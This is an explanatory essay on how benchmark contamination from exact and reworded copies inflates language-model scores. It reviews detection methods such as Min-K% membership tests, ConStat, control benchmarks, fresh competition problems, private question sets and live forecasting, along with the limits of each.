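Large numbers of altered copies can outweigh the exact ones. Shilov and colleagues looked at passages that occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a training dataset whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. Each passage also had about 4,000 copies with small changes. If each altered copy counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, together they are worth at least 2,400 exact copies. However, such passages are often formulaic, like Wikipedia articles about French villages, and few test questions occur that often.

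These values can't be converted directly into benchmark points. The passages were generated text without a question or an answer, and the researchers measured memory for the exact wording. A model can answer the question about Janet's ducks without remembering its wording if it remembers that the result is 18 dollars or how to calculate it. A reworded copy may therefore count for more in a benchmark than the 0.13 to 0.34 in the table. The finetuning on MuSR supports this, since newly written stories helped about as much as exact copies.

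### Practice or contamination

If most of the gain from altered copies comes from practice, it isn't obviously a sign of wrongdoing. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", which includes any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data or choosing data because it improves benchmark scores. They don't consider this malpractice, but they think it makes comparisons between models misleading.

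Their evidence comes from 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then finetuned all the models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap disappeared.

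Memorised test questions could also have given the newer models their lead, so the researchers changed the format of the tests. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally test which of several answers a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the answers as options to choose from, as in MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The lead on MMLU itself disappeared when the researchers removed the list of options. Memorised MMLU questions would not help with ARC, so the newer models had probably just become better at multiple-choice tests.

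This can change which model looks best. Finetuning the models equally moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same practice before a test instead of trying to forbid practice. They compare this to altitude training. Runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training afterwards, and it became common among athletes.

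Spiesberger and colleagues study much the same effect, which they call soft contamination. In their view, a benchmark such as MuSR is supposed to measure general reasoning, and a score no longer measures that if it rises because the model has practised murder mysteries. They discuss the objection that developers may want to train models on every common task, in which case it hardly matters how well a model handles unfamiliar ones. They accept this aim as legitimate, but reply that developers should state it openly, and that even very broad practice may not prepare a model for new kinds of problems.

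Much of the disagreement is about what a score should mean. A high MBPP score after much practice on short Python functions is accurate information for a company that wants a model to write such functions, but it is misleading as evidence that the model can plan a large program. HumanEval scores rose along with MBPP scores in the finetuning experiment, so some of the practice carries over, but HumanEval also consists of short functions.

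The two groups' definitions conflict most over different problems with the same solution method, such as the questions about Emil's and Diane's ages. Spiesberger and colleagues count them as duplicates, but under Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' distinction they would more naturally count as practice. Comparing seen and unseen questions is one way to settle such cases by measurement. A training example works like a leaked answer if it helps with one particular test question much more than with the others, and like practice if it helps equally with all of them.

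By this measure, the exact copies in the four-in-10,000 experiment acted mainly as leaked answers and the altered copies mainly as practice. The Llama 2 results can't be classified because every test question had a copy in the training data.

Equal finetuning corrects only for differences in practice. A model that has memorised the answers to particular questions could keep its advantage, although finetuning also erased some of what Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had memorised. The method also needs a lot of suitable practice material, which exists for school mathematics but not for many newer benchmarks. Nobody has checked whether the 600,000 mathematics problems include reworded GSM8K test questions. If they do, the finetuning also gave every model the same contamination.

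## Testing a model without finding the copy

The experiments on seen and unseen questions worked because the researchers knew what they had added to the training data. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, because the developers of most leading models don't publish their training data. Without that data, outsiders can only give the model questions and study its answers or, for some models, the probabilities it assigns to each token.

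### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict a text better after training on it, so the simplest test measures the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign of membership.

Min-K%, a widely used variant, considers only the tokens that the model finds least likely. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) explains, it assumes that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words. The score is

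Min-K% = average of log p(token | all earlier tokens) over the k% least likely tokens

Suppose a question has ten tokens and k is 20, so only two tokens count. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. A model that has memorised the question might give them 0.2 and 0.5, for a score of −1.2. The tester chooses a cutoff and assumes that any question that scores above it was in the training data.

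Min-K%++ refines Min-K% by adjusting for places where any continuation would be hard to predict, such as the start of a sentence. From each token's log-probability, it subtracts the mean log-probability of the possible next tokens, then divides by the standard deviation of those log-probabilities. It then averages the lowest k% of the resulting scores, as Min-K% does with raw log-probabilities.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five membership tests on models trained on the Pile. They could check the results because the dataset is public. They measured how often a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing would give 50%, and on the whole dataset the five tests reached only 51% to 56% for the largest model (12 billion parameters).

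The result depends heavily on the choice of unseen texts. These are the figures for Wikipedia articles and the same model:

| Unseen articles | Loss | Min-K% | Loss compared with a second model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same period as the training articles | 52% | 52% | 58% |
| Sharing at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training data | 67% | 64% | 68% |
| Written from August 2023 onwards | 68% | 72% | 80% |

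The tests seem to work much better in the last row, but Duan and colleagues attribute this to the age of the articles. Newer articles contain new names and topics, so they are harder for a model to predict even if it has memorised nothing. A tester who uses recent text to set the cutoff may therefore be measuring the text's age.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results in the first row. The models went through their very large training data only about once, so they memorized little of any one text. Unseen articles also share many phrases with the training data, which makes them hard to distinguish from articles the models have seen.

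A negative result from such a test is weak evidence. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% to support the claim that its test questions were largely absent from the models' training data, but Min-K% does little better than guessing and can't establish this. The paper also states the rule backwards, so that a high score counts as a sign of unseen text.

Other tests use the order of the questions. A benchmark's file lists them in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than others. A tester can compare the probability of the original list with that of 99 shuffled lists. If the order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on it, the original has a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, note that such methods need the order to have leaked along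 with the questions. These tests would miss a single question posted on a forum, or a complete copy in a different order.

### What rewording does to membership tests

Membership tests measure how well a model predicts particular strings, so rewording weakens them. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with others of similar meaning. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of unseen texts, the loss test flagged only about 2.5% of the altered texts, and the comparison with a second model flagged 4% to 8%. Both tests were therefore less likely to flag a lightly edited training text than an unseen one.

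This experiment reverses the usual situation, in which the altered copy is in the training data and the tester has the original. Dekoninck and colleagues created the usual situation by finetuning Llama 2 and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on benchmark questions. They analyzed 61 models, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones.

They report the percentage of models that each method detected, from which the separate numbers follow:

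| Method | Trained on originals: detected out of 46 | Trained on reworded questions: detected out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 39 | 4 |
| Three other membership tests | 35–36 | 5–7 |
| The only membership test that needed no tuning | 10 | 0 |

Min-K% detected 85% of the models trained on original questions but only 27% of those trained on reworded ones. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers tuned the cutoffs on questions they knew the models had not seen, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Spiesberger and colleagues prefer to search the training data, which is possible only when it is open, because tests that depend on matching strings are unlikely to reveal the effect of semantic duplicates.

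### Comparing a benchmark with a new version

If a model has memorised a benchmark's answers, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of newly written problems that imitate GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic, from the same year, changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. However, a lower score on a new version may mean only that its questions are harder.

The method of Dekoninck and colleagues, also called ConStat, corrects for this by testing other models too:

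1. Score about 20 reference models on the original benchmark and on the new version.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the original score from the new one.
3. Score the suspected model on the new version and read its expected original score from the curve.
4. Subtract this from its actual original score.
5. Repeat the calculation with random samples of the questions and reference models to see how much the difference varies.

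In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60% on the new version and 72% on the original. The curve predicts only 37% on the original, so the model scores 35 points higher than expected. Comparing the two scores directly would have shown a gap of only 12 points.

The choice of new version determines what the method can detect. Reworded questions show whether a model depends on the exact wording, while new questions of the same type show whether it has learned the answers to particular questions, however they are worded. With new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 finetuned models, including at least 14 of the 15 trained on reworded questions. All 61 were contaminated, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms.

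Among the well-known models of the time, Mistral 7B scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points higher than expected from its result on the new questions. Llama 3 70B scored about 8 points higher than expected on ARC, a science test. None of the reference models scored significantly lower than expected on reworded questions.

These estimates are relative to the reference models. If all of them have gained 10 points from contamination, a model with the same gain appears uncontaminated. A language model may also do better on questions it wrote itself, so Dekoninck and colleagues consider the method unreliable for the model that generated the new version.

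A model that has trained on many variants may show no drop. In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on rewritten murder mysteries improved Olmo 3's scores about equally on the seen and unseen halves of MuSR, so comparing the two halves would have revealed nothing suspicious. Testing the model on new mysteries of the same type would probably not have revealed the gain either.

Dekoninck and colleagues would not regard this as a failure of the method, because they define contamination by its effect, as a score that is too high and doesn't carry over to similar tests. Under this definition, a developer can avoid detection only by making the model better at the task in general. But comparing a model's MuSR score with its score on more MuSR questions can't show whether a high score reflects general reasoning.

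### Close variants and fragile answers

A model can also fail on a variant without having memorised the original. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains newly written questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It has 136 families, each with an initial question and three close variants, which may have different names, layouts or answers. The researchers gave each question six times to each of 18 recent models.

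The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated the share of families in which a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the family's four questions four times. For the same five models, that share was only 80% to 92%. Even a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each try would get all 16 right only 85% of the time.

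Memorising the initial questions can't explain these failures, because the questions were new and the 12 best models were about equally reliable on the initial questions and the variants. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made a mistake, it answered three of the four questions correctly every time and failed only on the other one. If a benchmark had published one of the three easy questions and a tester had used the harder one as its variant, the lower score on the variant would have looked like contamination.

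Sometimes nearly all models fail on the same variant. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on one question, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. The researchers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic. A tester can use reference models to correct for a variant that is hard for every model, but not for one model's erratic mistakes. A tester needs many questions and several tries at each to account for those.

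Kelly and colleagues also found errors that suggest memorization. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition. These errors show that a model can remember a riddle from its training data, but they don't show that anyone trained it on a test, because such riddles are widespread.

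The failure rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so they are weak evidence about memorised text.

### Removing information from the question

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for scores that rise when they should fall. In one condition, a copy of a model passes a multiple-choice question as completely as possible to a second copy, which answers it. In the other, several copies each delete part of the question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined output.

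Several models scored higher in the second condition, although less information and more noise should not improve the answers. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments together reactivate memories of the benchmark or of similar texts. In principle, the method could therefore detect reworded copies that a membership test would miss.

Other explanations are possible. Several copies of the model work on the question in the second condition but only one in the first. A rewrite may also make the question clearer or include a useful step towards the answer. A fairer comparison would use the same number of copies in both conditions, with those in the first told to pass on the question unchanged. The audit also used only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that scores 80%, although asking the same questions in both conditions reduces the uncertainty. A better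 test would apply the method to models with known training data, half of them contaminated, and check whether it identifies the contaminated ones.

### Control benchmarks

Outsiders can also use control benchmarks, as the finetuning experiments on Olmo 3 did. If a model's score rises on one benchmark but not on its control, the model may have learned something specific to the first. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control alongside each benchmark and choosing a control on which the model scores well above chance.

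Controls can reveal inflated scores even when the training data contains no copy. In May 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues examined the three highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Judging by controls outside the ranking, the models scored over 10 points higher than expected on three of its benchmarks. Selection may explain this, since the leaderboard included thousands of models, and many developers combined existing models and kept whichever combination scored best. Kaggle guards against the same problem with a separate final test set.

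But a difference between a model's scores on a benchmark and its control may have a cause other than contamination. Phi-2 scored 59% on GSM8K, about 39 points more than expected from its MathQA result. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers, whereas the version of MathQA in this study required it to choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Phi-2, a small model trained to reason in steps, needed to write out its reasoning to do well.

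A benchmark gain no larger than the control's is also hard to interpret. When Olmo 3 was trained on reworded MBPP exercises, its score on the control, HumanEval, rose even more than its MBPP score. Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell whether the model had improved at short Python exercises or at programming in general. The training data may also contain copies of the control's problems.

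### New competition problems

Questions written after a model's training can't have been in its training data. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on problems from mathematics competitions within hours or days of each contest. Its leaderboard adds a warning to results from models released after the contest.

The researchers also compared each model's score on AIME 2024, which had long been online, with its score on the new problems in AIME 2025. AIME is an American competition for school pupils, with two 15-problem exams a year. They used the students' results to correct for differences in difficulty between the years. For example, if the score that put a student in the top 1% was the same in both years, a model at that level should also score the same in both.

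Many models scored higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points above the prediction. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, which suggests that developers' training data contains fewer copies of its problems.

A difference of 10 points could still be due to the choice of problems. Balunovic and colleagues give an interval of about ±9 points for a model that solves half of AIME 2025, but they treat four tries at each of the 30 problems as 120 independent answers. If the model solves each problem either every time or never, the interval for its performance on similar problems is about ±18 points. The 2024 problems may also have suited language models better than students. This would raise all the models' scores, so it doesn't easily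 explain why QwQ-32B-Preview stands out.

New problems can have old equivalents. Using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, and tips from another researcher, Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem online. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number 17 divides the number 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. An older question on the website Quora asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The two have almost no wording in common, but the rest of the solution is the same:

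9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

So b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, which makes b 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

The eight problems make up 27% of AIME 2025. Most were easy and strong models would probably have solved them anyway, so they need not have raised scores by 27 points. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that the eight problems did not affect the overall results. But the example shows that a recent date rules out copies of the new text but not earlier versions of the same problem.

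New problems also soon fall within the period covered by models' training data. *USA* (2026), a September 2026 paper on training language agents, still uses AIME 2025 and states that this benchmark can reduce the risk of contamination for models whose training data ends before February 2025. Few current models meet this condition. The paper also uses 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT, which are safer but still too old for models trained since then.

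### Private questions

Another option is to keep most of the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. The published questions rank models almost exactly as the whole set does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If a later model scores higher on the public questions than on the private ones by a much wider margin than earlier models did, it has probably trained on the public questions or on versions of them.

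Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify a private benchmark's results, and that its owners may give only some companies access. Private questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, offered $500,000 in prizes to attract contributions. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so their secrecy depends partly on what the developer does with them.

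Keeping test data secret doesn't prevent equivalents from existing elsewhere. The organisers of M4 kept the test values private, but copies of some were in other series they published. A private set of simple Python exercises would have the same weakness, because the web is full of solutions to such exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend constantly renewing benchmarks or drawing their questions at random from a growing pool. This makes the particular questions harder to copy, but a model can still train on other questions of the same type.

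### Forecasting values that don't exist yet

The M6 competition, the successor to M5, was a live contest like the AI Weather Quest. Meyer and colleagues describe how entrants had to forecast the future values of financial assets. Forecasting future values rules out copies of the test values on any scale or under any name. It also rules out indirect leakage, because no related series covered the test period when entrants submitted their forecasts.

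Meyer and colleagues describe two attempts to bring this approach to time series foundation models. TempusBench, from 2025, has 48 forecasting tasks from sources not in any known training collection, and also proposes testing on live data. Fidel-TS, from the same year, takes its data from live sources with restricted access. Unused historical sources are less secure than future values because they may include renamed copies such as Elecdemand.

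Even with future values, it is hard to measure how much leakage raised earlier scores. A model's error on old data, which it may have seen, can also differ from its error on data from after its release because the world changed between the two periods. In the stock-market test by Meyer and colleagues, even the version that had not trained on any index values from 2020 had half as much error after 1 May 2020 as before, probably because markets had become calmer. A change of this size could easily hide the 12% advantage that the other version had gained from training on the crash.

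The solution is to test a second model, one without leakage, on both periods and compare it with the suspect model within each period. If no such model exists, a simple statistical method can take its place, as long as the change in the data affects it and the suspect model about equally. The rain-gauge study avoided this difficulty by comparing different gauges over the same years.

Live tests also cover only the conditions that occur while they run. A year without a crash provides little evidence of how well a model would forecast one. Each later model is tested on new outcomes, so its score may not be comparable with earlier ones.

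### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest case of a test with no answer to copy. Kelly and colleagues cite two announcements from 2026. The first reported AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The second reported a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so no training text could have contained a finished proof to reword or translate.

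A model can still learn methods and partial results for open problems from its training data, as mathematicians learn them from papers. Contamination may inflate a model's GSM8K or MBPP score, but copied answers can't explain all the progress in AI. However, open problems are a poor replacement for benchmarks because nobody knows in advance how hard they are, each can be solved for the first time only once, and one that a model fails to solve may be impossible.
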